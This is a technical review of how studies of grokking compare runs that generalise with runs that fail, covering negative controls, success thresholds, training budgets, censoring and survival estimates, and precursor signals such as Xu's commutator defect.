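# Negative controls in studies of training dynamics: comparing runs that generalise with runs that fail

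## Grokking and the purpose of comparing successful with failed runs

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network first fits its training data, but for a long time it does no better than guessing on unseen examples. Then, often abruptly, it gets nearly all of them right. Many networks fit their training data but never generalise, at least not in the time researchers train them for. To find out what changes inside a network before it generalises, researchers compare runs that grokked with runs that failed, and they often call the failed runs negative controls.

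The standard example is modular addition. Modulo 97, the numbers go from 0 to 96 and sums wrap round, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on tables of this kind and gave the effect its name. They encoded each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained on a random share of the entries and kept the rest for testing. Training accuracy and test accuracy are the shares of each set that the network answers correctly. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 1%.

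A training run is a single training of a network from one random start under fixed settings. At each step, an optimiser adjusts the weights, the network's internal numbers, to reduce the error on a batch of training examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The training budget is the maximum number of steps or epochs in a run. Power and colleagues set it at 100,000 steps for most experiments.

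One setting matters more than most. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, on top of whatever change the training error calls for:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w)$$

Here $u$ is the optimiser's update, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Power and colleagues found that a network needed less than half as much training data with weight decay as with most other changes they tried. A common explanation is that a network can give equally confident answers with smaller weights if it computes the sum than if it memorises the table, so steadily shrinking the weights favours computing. The computation is well understood. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as representing each number as an angle on a circle, at a few different frequencies, and adding the angles.

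But grokking can occur without weight decay. The best-known example of grokking, from Power and colleagues, is a run on division modulo 97 with half the table for training and no weight decay. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They had allowed ten times their usual number of training steps for this experiment, and the run would have counted as a failure under the usual limit.

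### Two runs that look alike

Suppose two runs at step 50,000 have the same accuracy curves so far, with perfect training accuracy and 1% test accuracy, but only one will go on to generalise. Xu (2026) writes in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that such a model may be on the verge of grokking or may never generalise. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as separate events, and says that similar curves can conceal different reasons for the gap between these events.

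Training runs can grok or fail to grok under identical settings. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer of about 12,000 parameters on (a·b + c·d) modulo 10 with 2,000 examples, and 4 of 10 seeds grokked, although all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. In another experiment, Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and therefore the rounding. This changed 49 of 300 same-seed outcomes but had no detectable effect on the overall rate of grokking.

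The comparison matters beyond arithmetic because developers of large models would like advance notice of new abilities. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, treats the lack of such warning as a safety problem. Ordinary training curves may not provide it, because *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports jumps on benchmark tasks after the pretraining loss had levelled off. A precursor, an internal measurement that changes before behaviour does, could provide the warning, and several researchers have proposed one. For example, Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, reports that a measurement on gradients separates runs that generalise from those that fail, and does so 100–200 epochs early.

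A precursor that researchers have looked for only in successful runs may be present in every run. Suppose that some internal quantity rises before test accuracy in all the grokked runs of a study. This gives the probability of the signal $S$ in a run that groks, $P(S\mid G)$. Anyone watching a new run needs the reverse, the probability that it will grok given the signal, and that depends on how often the signal also appears in failed runs, $F$:

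$$P(G\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid G)\,P(G)}{P(S\mid G)\,P(G)+P(S\mid F)\,P(F)}$$

Suppose 40% of runs grok. If a signal appears in every run, including the failed ones, the chance that a run with the signal will grok is still 40%. If the signal appears in all grokked runs but only a tenth of failed ones, that chance rises to 87%. Observing more grokked runs cannot distinguish these two cases, because the signal appears in every grokked run in both.

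Memorisation precedes grokking but does not predict which runs will grok, because failed runs memorise their training sets too. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained 180 networks, of which 179 grokked, and tracked how far their hidden units had organised around a common pattern. All 179 memorised their training sets before they grokked, and on average memorisation preceded grokking by a wider margin than any of the organisation signals did. Sivasankar withdrew the causal and predictive claims of an earlier version, in part because a signal's lead over grokking could not distinguish organisation from memorisation.

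*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) provides a less trivial case. Xu updates a model on training batch A and then batch B, repeats this from the same starting point in the opposite order, and measures the distance between the two results. The order makes no difference where the loss surface is flat, so the distance indicates curvature. On four arithmetic operations that grokked, curvature began to rise 600–1,600 steps before generalisation. It also grew by a factor of 30 to 50 on operations that never grokked. Without those failed runs, the rise would have looked like a nearly decisive sign of grokking. Xu concluded that it is necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" may be slightly too strong, because the later early-warning study found no detectable rise in one of the 12 grokked runs on SCAN, a task of turning commands into action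 sequences.

### Negative controls and case-control comparisons

The term "negative control" comes from the laboratory. An experimenter repeats the procedure without the key ingredient, or measures something the treatment cannot affect, and expects no effect. If one appears, something else caused it. Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the idea in epidemiology in 2010, and *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates their definition. The control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome it is testing, and it must share the bias structure of the comparison of interest, meaning the same hidden factors that could produce a false association.

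For example, a study of whether a flu vaccine prevents pneumonia could also count broken bones. The vaccine cannot prevent fractures, but frail people may be both less likely to get vaccinated and more likely to fall. If vaccinated people break fewer bones, frailty has probably distorted the pneumonia result too. An outcome that neither the vaccine nor frailty affects would show no difference even if frailty had distorted the pneumonia result, which is why Bots and colleagues regard the shared bias as essential under this definition. Political scientists and economists use a closely related method called the placebo test. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* cites a definition of it as a check for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold.

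*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) includes 15 control runs on random labels, where the network can memorise the answers but there is no rule to find. The paper's internal signal still had a measurable amplitude in these runs, though it was smaller than on real addition (p = 0.009). A signal of that size in an ordinary run is therefore not enough to show that the network has generalised.

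What such a control can test depends on what it leaves out of training. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) compares runs with weight decay to runs from the same seeds without it. This is a sound way to isolate the effect of weight decay, but it is not necessarily a negative control for grokking, because a network without weight decay may still grok, as the division run did.

For most "ungrokked" runs in the literature, researchers trained a pool of networks until the budget ran out, sorted the runs by test accuracy and then looked back through the logs for differences. Epidemiologists call this design a case-control comparison, in which they start from people with and without a disease and look back for differences in exposure. Wang's negative controls are of this type. They are the runs that "failed to generalize within the training budget", and nothing in their setup prevented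 them from generalising.

It matters whether failed runs are called a negative control, because runs grouped by outcome may not meet either condition for one. A model trained on random labels cannot generalise, so if a proposed precursor of generalisation appears there, that counts against the claim. A run that failed for other reasons might have generalised with a few thousand more steps. If the signal appears in such a run, it could be a false alarm or a correct warning of an event that the run ended too early to show, and the logs are not enough to tell which. The successful and failed groups may also have different biases, since they may differ in some setting that affects both the signal and the outcome.

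Sager and colleagues give a clear example of that second fault. They trained networks under different learning rules, meaning different combinations of an optimiser and a method of computing error signals. All the networks fitted the training set, but some rules led to grokking while others left test accuracy near zero for 15,000 epochs. At the end of training they measured how much weight lay in directions that do not affect the training answers. The averages fell between 5.3 and 8.5 for rules that grokked and the values between 26 and 135 for rules that only memorised, with no overlap across nine configurations of three seeds each. Within a single rule, however, the measurement did not predict the outcome. A case-control comparison of all the runs together would have found that the measurement perfectly separated success from failure, but only because it separated the learning rules.

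Case-control comparisons are still a reasonable way to find candidate signals, and they take little extra work once the runs exist. But they cannot support the inference that the term "negative control" suggests.

### What "the same architecture" leaves free

Networks with the same architecture can differ in size, so a shared architecture, which papers often cite to support a comparison, doesn't fully match the two groups. In Wang's study, the shared architecture is one layer and four attention heads, the parallel components through which a transformer relates one symbol to another. Width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each symbol, varies. The grokked group covers six widths, from 24 to 128, and its largest network has 17 times as many parameters as its smallest. The failed group includes networks of every available width. A difference between the groups could therefore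 be due to network size.

Even when width is held constant, weight decay can confound the comparison. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) concludes that weight decay governs both whether and when a network groks, while architecture mostly affects the stability and speed of training. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* reports that, across four operations and two model sizes, the share of runs that grokked rose from 7 of 40 at the weakest setting to 40 of 40 at the strongest. Pooling these runs and sorting them by outcome would produce a failed group made up largely of runs with weak decay. Weak decay leaves weights larger, so almost any measurement that depends on the size of the weights would differ between the groups, possibly long before test accuracy changed. More decay does not always help. In Ootani's small transformer, the grokking rate rose from 20% to 90%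 as decay increased, then fell to zero.

The fraction of the table used for training has a similar effect. Power and colleagues trained networks to compose permutations of five objects and found that, when the training set was about 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. On Ootani's composite task, none of 10 seeds grokked when trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, but the same network learned the task almost perfectly with 40%.

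Whether a run counts as failed can also depend on the training budget, which is not a property of the network. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a study of a method for speeding up grokking, allows 150,000 steps for runs with weight decay and 4,000,000 for runs without it, because grokking can take longer without weight decay. If the limit had been 150,000 for both, some slow runs could have been counted as failures before they had time to grok.

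Runs that differ only in seed make the tightest comparison, because a signal that separates those that generalise from those that fail cannot be a by-product of width, weight decay, data fraction or training budget. The signal may still reflect a chance difference in training data, since in many studies the seed also determines which entries of the table the network is trained on.

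## How a run is labelled as grokked or failed

Before comparing runs that differ only in seed, researchers have to sort them into successes and failures, and they have no standard rule for this. In most studies, they set a threshold for test accuracy, decide whether a run must stay above it or only reach it, and fix a training budget. Some also require a minimum delay between fitting the training data and generalising, or drop runs whose curves are too messy to analyse. Any of these choices can change how a run is labelled.

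### Thresholds and crossings

The rules also vary across three further studies of modular arithmetic. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, look for an early signal in a network's confidence in the correct answers. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, ask whether a network's weight matrices become simpler before or after it generalises. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, compare the weights of networks trained from different seeds. The table compares their rules with those of Xu, Ootani and the Wang who proposed the gradient measurement.

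| Study | A run counts as grokked if its test accuracy... | Grokking time |
|---|---|---|
| Wang (gradient study) | exceeds 99% at any snapshot | first such snapshot |
| Wang and colleagues | reaches 99% at any step | first such step |
| Xu | is at least 98% at three evaluations in a row | first step at 90% |
| Mehendale and Chopra | is at least 95% at the end of training | first logged step at 95% |
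| Ootani | reaches 70% at any point | not part of the label |
| Opus and Lu | stays at 99% or above for 1,000 epochs | first epoch at 50% |

A run that rises to 85% and stays there succeeds under Ootani's rule and fails under the other five. A run that reaches 99% once and then drops to 60% succeeds under Ootani's rule and both Wang rules, but fails under Xu's rule and under Opus and Lu's. It also fails under Mehendale and Chopra's rule, although it would still have a grokking time.

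The exact threshold matters little if test accuracy jumps from near zero to near 100%, but it doesn't always jump that far. In Xu's study, test accuracy never exceeded 78% on the two operations that failed to grok, well below the 90% at which Xu measures the grokking time. Guessing would give only about 1%, though, so a network near 78% has learned a good deal, and it would count as grokked under a 70% threshold.

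Requiring a run to stay above the threshold avoids counting a brief spike as grokking, but researchers must then choose which check in the streak to record as the grokking time. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) requires six checks in a row at 95% or above, 100 steps apart, and records the last one. When it compares training speeds, it records the first check of a five-check streak. These two times can be 500 steps apart on the same curve. Xu's curvature signal rises 600–1,600 steps before grokking, so a 500-step difference would be a large part of that lead. Xu's 90% threshold is conservative because a lower threshold gives an earlier grokking time and therefore a shorter lead.

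Grokking is by definition delayed, but most of these rules don't check for a delay, though Wang and colleagues do set aside runs that generalised early. In Ootani's small transformer, training accuracy is only slightly ahead of test accuracy, so the study's "grokking rates" are closer to rates of generalisation. Wang also applies the term to XOR, where the network trains on all four possible inputs, leaving no test set. Wang describes the jump in accuracy there as an abrupt learning event rather than delayed generalisation in the usual sense.

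### The training budget and censored runs

Opus and Lu give the clearest example of how much the budget matters. They trained 16 networks on random labels and 48 on addition modulo 113, the latter with 16 seeds at each of three data fractions. Each run stopped once its test accuracy had stayed at 99% or above for 1,000 consecutive epochs, or at epoch 40,000 if it never did. None of the 16 runs trained on 25% of the addition table grokked, while 11 did at 30% and all 16 did at 40%.

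With 30% of the table, the first run to stop did so at epoch 31,063, so its 1,000 epochs above 99% must have begun just after epoch 30,000. If Opus and Lu had set the budget at 30,000 epochs, all 16 of these runs would have counted as failures. The 16 runs with 40% of the table would still have counted as successes, because the slowest stopped at epoch 26,838. The rates would have been 0, 0 and 16 out of 16, and 30% of the table would have looked like too little.

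The effect of the budget also depends on the threshold. One of the runs with 30% of the table passed 50% test accuracy at epoch 28,861, so a study with a 50% threshold and a 30,000-epoch budget would have recorded at least one success.

The actual budget of 40,000 epochs may also have cut some runs short. The 11 successful runs passed 50% between epochs 28,861 and 37,838, and Opus and Lu think that some of the other five might have grokked with a larger budget. They did not extend them because extending selected runs after seeing the results would have broken their preregistered plan. Under their stopping rule, a run that first reached 99% after about epoch 39,000 would also count as a failure, even with perfect test accuracy, because it had no time to complete the required 1,000 epochs.

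The runs with 25% of the table ended with a median test accuracy of 0.87%, about what guessing would give, but they might still have grokked later. The three rates also don't isolate the effect of data fraction, because Opus and Lu used a different random split of the table for each fraction, and some splits may be easier to learn from than others.

Statisticians call the five unfinished runs censored, a term from survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for an event such as death or relapse to happen. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) describes censoring as the case in which a study ends before the event has occurred for every subject. Each subject gets a time and an indicator $\delta$, which is 1 if the event happened at that time and 0 if observation stopped first. A failed run from Opus and Lu is therefore (40,000,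 0), where 40,000 is a lower bound on its grokking time. Labelling the run "failed" drops that number, so readers can easily take "not by epoch 40,000" to mean "never".

Keeping the number makes it possible to combine runs that had different budgets. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which here gives the share of runs that have not grokked by time $t$:

$$\widehat{S}(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

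The $t_j$ are the times at which runs grokked, $d_j$ is the number that grokked at $t_j$, and $n_j$ is the number still training and not yet grokked just before $t_j$. Suppose two of ten runs grok by step 20,000, four others then reach the end of their training budget, and two of the remaining four grok by step 40,000. Counting labels gives a grokking rate of 40%. The estimator gives $\widehat{S}=0.8\times0.5=0.4$, so about 60% of runs would grok by step 40,000 if all were trained that long.

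This only works if the reason for stopping a run has nothing to do with how close it was to grokking. A fixed budget meets that condition. Abandoning runs that look hopeless violates it, as does giving slow settings a longer budget and then pooling all the runs. The estimator also covers only the time up to the longest budget, so it can't distinguish runs that would grok later from runs that never would.

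Learning more about a censored case requires observing it for longer. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose record ends at 2.4 years. Five more years of follow-up might show that she died at 3.5 years, or that she was still alive at 7.4. Training runs are much easier to follow up than patients, because a researcher who has saved the full training state can resume the run.

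Some runs labelled as failed in published comparisons may only have been slow. Mehendale and Chopra trained 15 transformers for 25,000 steps. Fourteen grokked, and they used the other as a negative control, along with six runs that had weaker weight decay. They later trained 15 more seeds at the original settings, and all of them grokked. Since 29 of the 30 runs grokked, at between 6,500 and 21,000 steps, the exception was more likely slow than unable to grok. In the same study, they trained a simpler network without attention at three learning rates. At the lowest rate, only one of five seeds grokked within 100,000 steps, while every seed did at the two higher rates. A lower learning rate slows training, so some of the four failures may just have needed more steps.

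### Keeping only runs with the right curve

Some studies select runs by the shape of their accuracy curves as well as by the outcome. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, briefly changed the weight decay at many points before generalisation and measured how much this hastened or delayed it. They needed runs with a long flat stretch in which to make these changes and a single clear moment of generalisation that they could time.

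Their main task gives the network two numbers from 0 to 47 and asks whether both are even or both odd. They trained 1,000 networks for 10,000 epochs each and kept a run only if it met three conditions:

- at least 5,000 epochs passed between 99% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy;
- test accuracy rose from 55% to 75% in fewer than 1,000 epochs;
- test accuracy at the end of training was at least 95%.

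A run counted as reaching an accuracy level in the first two conditions only if it stayed there for the next three evaluations. Of the 1,000 runs, 177 ended at 95% or above and 105 met all the conditions. Lin and Wang analysed only the first 30 of these 105, in order of seed number, because each run required thousands of additional training branches.

Their second task is to find whether the sum of three particular bits in a 50-bit string is odd or even. For this task they also required test accuracy to climb from 60% to 99% without dipping, and only 24 of 508 runs qualified. On a third task, a version of modular addition, networks grokked so consistently that the researchers used 16 seeds without screening.

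This is reasonable for Lin and Wang's purpose, and taking runs in seed order prevented them from picking the ones that best fitted their hypothesis. But we can't tell from the 30 analysed runs how often networks grok on the parity task. About one in ten networks met the strict criteria for grokking. Another 72 generalised well but too early or too gradually to qualify, and the findings from the 30 runs may not hold for those networks.

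The selection also prevents any conclusion about whether the changes that Lin and Wang observed before generalisation predict it. Their main analysis excludes the 823 runs that ended below 95%, and the same changes might have occurred in those runs. The unscreened addition task showed the same pattern, which is some reassurance that screening did not create it, but that group had no failed runs either. Some of the 823 runs would probably have reached 95% with more training. The run that Lin and Wang use as their main example did so at about epoch 9,600, only some 400 epochs before the end of the budget.

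### How stable the label is

Even with a fixed rule and a generous budget, a single run may be weak evidence. Ootani reports grokking as a rate, usually over ten or more seeds, and keeps the processor type and number of threads fixed within each experiment. Ootani compares two conditions using the same seeds, so each pair of runs has the same data split, batch order and starting weights. With ten seeds, the rate is still uncertain by 15–30 percentage points in either direction, and Ootani treats differences smaller than about 30 points as noise.

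In the thread experiment, which used addition modulo 10, 74 of 300 seeds succeeded on one thread and 81 on four. Switching from one thread to four changed the outcome for 49 seeds, of which 21 went from success to failure and 28 from failure to success. One seed's best accuracy fell from 80% to zero, and another's rose from 25% to 100%. The confidence interval rules out a shift in the overall success rate of more than about 7 percentage points. Moving from a CPU to a GPU at the same numerical precision changed 19 of 100 outcomes, but the number of successes went only from 86 to 85.

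If the change of threads had redrawn every outcome at random at the same overall rates, about 115 of the 300 would have flipped. Only 49 did, so the seed clearly still mattered. In the GPU experiment, random redrawing would have flipped about 25 of 100, which is not far above the 19 that Ootani observed. A seed's outcome on one processor was therefore a fairly poor predictor of its outcome on the other.

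Flipped seeds limit how well any precursor can predict whether a run will grok. Two copies of a flipped seed start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order, differing only in rounding, yet one groks and the other fails. A signal measured before the rounding differences have grown will be nearly identical in both copies, so it must give the wrong prediction for one of them.

Ootani describes three conclusions that early runs seemed to support but later experiments overturned. The network appeared unable to learn (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, a change in thread count appeared to cut the grokking rate from 95% to 55%, and using a GPU appeared to cut it from 95% to 45%. The thread and GPU effects disappeared in paired comparisons. Ootani blames the choice of seeds for all three conclusions, but that doesn't explain the first, because all 10 seeds had failed and it was more training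 data that overturned the conclusion. Running more seeds protects against an unlucky draw but doesn't show whether a failure is specific to one setting.

Because the 70% threshold is a convention, Ootani recalculated the results at 60% and 80%. The number of outcomes that changed with thread count ranged from 45 to 62 out of 300. For the GPU comparison the range was wider, from 8 to 23 out of 100, but the overall rate did not detectably shift at any threshold. The rate at the best weight decay was more sensitive, falling from 90% to 70% when the threshold rose from 70% to 80%, because two of those ten runs had peaked between those two thresholds.

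A 70% threshold is risky in that weight-decay experiment because a network could pass it without learning to add. Ootani trained on 80 of the 100 possible sums, which left 20 for testing. A network that had memorised its training set and learned only that a + b equals b + a could answer any test sum whose mirror image was in the training set. With a random split and a few lucky guesses on the rest, it would get about 75% of the test sums right on average, so it would usually pass at 70% and fail at 80%.

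### Runs that generalise and then collapse

A run can also meet any of these criteria and later stop generalising. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps, then fell to about 50% while training accuracy remained perfect. With some weight decay, the drop was very slight. Test accuracy also collapsed in a transformer that they trained on modular addition for much longer than usual.

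For a run like this, the label depends on when training stops and on which accuracy the rule uses. The run counts as a success under a rule based on best accuracy, however long training continues. If the rule uses final accuracy, the run is a success when training stops at one million steps and a failure when it stops at ten million. Xu and Opus and Lu stop each run soon after it meets their criterion, so they could not have observed a later collapse.

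A collapsed network is a misleading negative control. It has perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, like a network that has not grokked yet, but its weights can be quite different. Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and looked for eigenvalues too large to come from a random matrix. In their digit network, they found none before or during grokking and several after the collapse. A researcher who mixes collapsed runs with runs that never generalised could therefore find a difference from the grokked group that has nothing to do with the approach to grokking.

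Training accuracy can also fall during a collapse. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* follows five transformers trained with the Muon optimiser. In each, both training and test accuracy fell below 90% between steps 16,056 and 18,069, after a sustained period of grokking. These five were chosen for close analysis, so they don't indicate how common such failures are. They also show that a brief collapse in test accuracy can be missed if it begins and ends between two evaluations.

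### Delays that come from the training recipe

Prakash and Martin used an unusual setup for their digit network, multiplying the initial weights by eight and training on 1,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier example of grokking on MNIST with a similar setup and concluded that the delayed generalisation was spurious.

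Chou and colleagues separated the network's last layer, which produces the answer, from the earlier layers, which turn the image into an internal representation. At intervals during training, they fitted a new last layer to the representation and measured its accuracy. This accuracy fell during the plateau, so training was making the representation worse. It should have risen if the network had been slowly learning something general. When they used ordinary initial weights and more of the training images, both the deterioration and the delay disappeared.

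The disappearance of the delay is not very strong evidence by itself, because changing the settings can also remove it on algorithmic tasks, and Chou and colleagues use such runs as their non-grokking comparisons. The deterioration is stronger evidence. On modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, the representation was already improving before test accuracy rose, whereas on MNIST it got worse early in training. A signal that separates these MNIST runs from ordinary ones might only be detecting that damage.

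A label based on accuracy can also group together networks that solve a task in different ways. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) trained transformers on questions that take two steps, such as "where was this person's mother born?". In one experiment, which added training facts for the second step, the accuracy curves looked like grokking. Other grokked networks in the study first worked out the intermediate answer (here, who the mother is) in their middle layers, but this network did not. It was also less able to apply what it had learned to new facts. A precursor of the two-step mechanism could correctly be absent from such a run, but any rule based on test accuracy would label the run as grokked and count the absence as a miss.

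## Kinds of failed run and what each can rule out

What a failed run can test depends on why it failed. Howe calls failed runs negatives and divides them into three kinds. A budget-censored negative would have succeeded with more training. A structurally blocked negative has learned the wrong internal structure. A manufactured negative, also called a blocked run, is one the researcher built so that the capability cannot form, for example by removing the data needed to learn it.

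An alarm is false in a run that cannot generalise but may be correct in one that ran out of time. Structurally blocked runs are harder to judge, because a network that has settled on the wrong structure can have the same accuracy curves as one that is learning slowly.

Most researchers get their failed runs in one of the ways listed below. Each keeps some things the same as in the grokked runs and changes others. The table shows what we can conclude if a signal appears in the grokked runs but not in the failed ones.

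| Why the run failed | The signal is not just a result of... | It could still be a result of... |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed, same settings | the settings, or memorising the training set | an easier training set, if the seed also picks the data |
| Budget too small | memorising the training set | having trained for longer |
| No weight decay | the task, the architecture or the seed | weight decay itself |
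| Different task | the architecture or the optimiser | how hard the task is |
| Different split of the same table | the task or the amount of data | which examples the network saw |
| Random labels | memorising, or long training | other differences between learning noise and learning a rule |
| Architecture that cannot learn the rule | the task or the data | the architecture |

Failed seeds match successful ones most closely when every seed trains on the same examples. Opus and Lu trained 16 networks on the same 30% of the addition table, and 11 grokked while five did not. They left this group out of their main analysis because their plan required 12 networks with usable checkpoints before and after grokking.

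### Removing weight decay

*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* trained two-layer networks without attention on addition modulo 71, with and without weight decay. At each epoch, the study collected the last 20 weight updates and measured the ratio between the strengths of their second and third strongest directions. A detector fired when this ratio rose steeply. It fired in all 15 runs with weight decay and in none of the 15 runs from the same seeds without it.

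The seed, the task and the architecture therefore can't explain the difference, but weight decay could. In a further experiment, the same study kept the weight decay but replaced the networks' activation function, which squares its input, with the more common ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. These networks grokked too, but the detector fired in none of the 15, so neither weight decay nor grokking is enough to produce the signal.

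The clean result also depended on using a window of 20 updates. With a window of 10, the detector fired in all three control runs and in only one of three grokked runs. Even with a window of 20, it fired a median of 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%, too late to be a precursor.

Removing weight decay doesn't guarantee failure. In the modular arithmetic study, Xu trained 12 networks without weight decay on operations that grok with it, and one of them grokked at step 41,700. Xu also tracked the gap between the second and third strongest directions of recent updates. This gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay, and it shrank in only one run without weight decay, the one that grokked. That run is more informative than the other 11 controls because the gap's behaviour matched whether the network grokked, not whether weight decay was used. However, it is only one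 run, and Xu elsewhere describes the gap as staying high throughout the runs without weight decay.

### A different task: Xu's commutator defect

Xu's main controls are two operations that never grokked, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab. All networks were two-layer transformers with about 290,000 parameters, trained on half of each operation's table modulo 97 for up to 200,000 steps. With weight decay, four other operations grokked: a + b at about step 2,900, a − b at 3,400, a × b at 2,600 and a² + b² at 1,900. Xu repeated this at six learning rates, with three seeds each, and the same four operations grokked every time, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the two failures.

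The signal is the curvature measurement described earlier, which compares the results of updating on two batches in opposite orders. Xu calls it the commutator defect. Let $\theta$ be the current weights, $g_A$ and $g_B$ the gradients of the training loss on batches A and B, and $\eta$ a small fixed step size. Updating on A and then on B gives

$$\theta_{AB}=\theta-\eta\,g_A(\theta)-\eta\,g_B\big(\theta-\eta\,g_A(\theta)\big)$$

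and $\theta_{BA}$ is the same with A and B swapped. The defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the sizes of the two steps:

$$\mathcal{D}=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta\,g_A\rVert\;\lVert\eta\,g_B\rVert}$$

Xu computes it for nine pairs of batches at each measurement and takes the median.

For small steps, the difference between the two results is approximately

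$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B)$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the matrices of second derivatives, which describe the curvature of the loss on each batch. The gradient appears once in this difference and twice in the denominator of $\mathcal{D}$. If both gradients shrank tenfold while the curvature stayed the same, the defect would grow tenfold. Gradients shrink in any network that memorises its training set, so we might expect some growth in failed runs as well. Curvature tends to fall too as the training error vanishes, which could cancel part of the effect.

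The defect grew to 30–50 times its starting level in the failed runs and to 500–2,000 times that level on the four operations that grokked. The smallest growth in a grokked run was 513-fold and the largest in a failed run was 47-fold, so the groups didn't overlap. Compared directly, the defect was 10–1,000 times higher in the grokking operations than in the controls. Longer training can't explain this difference, because Xu stopped the grokked runs soon after they generalised.

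However, Xu notes that the groups' curves overlap early in training, before any network has grokked, so the defect can't yet be used to tell which group a run belongs to.

A control run would set off Xu's alarm if its defect met the criterion Xu uses to date the onset of the rise. Xu places the onset at the first step where the defect exceeds both an absolute floor of 20 and 10 times its baseline, the median of the first three measurements. In a later early-warning study, Xu explains that the floor is needed because the baseline may be near zero, and noise alone could then produce a tenfold rise.

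Growth of 30–50 times easily meets the first condition, but whether a run also meets the second, a floor of 20, depends on its baseline. A run with 47-fold growth passes 20 only if it started above about 0.43, and a run with 30-fold growth only if it started above about 0.67. The growth ratios that Xu reports are not enough to determine whether the controls passed the floor. Xu's conclusion that onset is "necessary but not sufficient" assumes that they did set off the alarm. If the floor stopped them, the rule distinguished these operations better than Xu recognises, but only because the floor was set at 20.

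That number doesn't suit every learning rate. The highest defect was around 10,000 at the slowest rate and about 20–60 at the fastest, where even a grokked run is barely above the floor. Of the 72 runs on the four grokking operations across the six rates, Xu's analysis of lead times uses the 43 that grokked with a detectable onset. Some of the others probably grokked too quickly for the method, since grokking took under 1,000 steps at the two fastest rates. Still, a rule that misses this many successful runs doesn't identify a necessary condition.

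The two failed operations are also imperfect negative controls. Test accuracy on them reached as much as 78%, so the moderate growth in the defect may have accompanied some real learning. These runs failed under particular settings and are not blocked runs, since nothing prevents a network from learning the operations in principle. Modulo 97, a² + ab + b² equals (a − 35b)(a − 61b), so the task is to multiply two simple sums, and networks with the same architecture grokked multiplication.

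A comparison across tasks also can't separate grokking from task difficulty. Xu's runs without weight decay partly avoid this problem because they use the same four operations that networks grok with weight decay. Xu reports that the defect accelerated to a comparable extent in these runs, although they did not generalise. These runs are better evidence than those on the two harder operations that a rising defect doesn't mean a network is about to grok.

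### The same task with a different split

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, stopped networks from grokking addition modulo 97 by changing only which half of the table they used for training. The task, architecture, optimiser and amount of data stayed the same. In an ordinary random split, a network may train on 3 + 8 and be tested on 8 + 3. Tian and colleagues always put both in the same half. They trained networks with ten seeds and different splits of this kind, and test accuracy stayed low.

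Two proposed signs of grokking still appeared in these runs. One was the slingshot, a sudden spike in training loss after the network has fitted its data. Earlier researchers had found that grokking almost always occurred near the start of such a spike, although some runs had spikes without grokking. The other was a concentration of the network's weights on a few frequencies, as in networks that have learned modular addition. It was much weaker than in a grokked network, but Tian and colleagues point out that it would have suggested slight progress where there was none.

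The design rules out several explanations, but the training sets still differ in how much information they contain. If a + b and b + a count as one fact, a random half of the table contains about 3,500 facts and a paired half about 2,400.

Even so, 2,400 facts can be enough, since another group, described below, trained transformers on the same task with only 1,881 table entries and all ten seeds grokked. Tian and colleagues also found that grokking gradually returned as they lowered the share of pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%. The failed runs may therefore be at the slow end of a continuous range, in which case a faint frequency pattern in them might correctly indicate very slow progress.

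### A perceptron and the spectral entropy threshold

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), who trained on 1,881 entries, proposed a numerical threshold for grokking in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They had to weaken the claim because of a failed run with another architecture.

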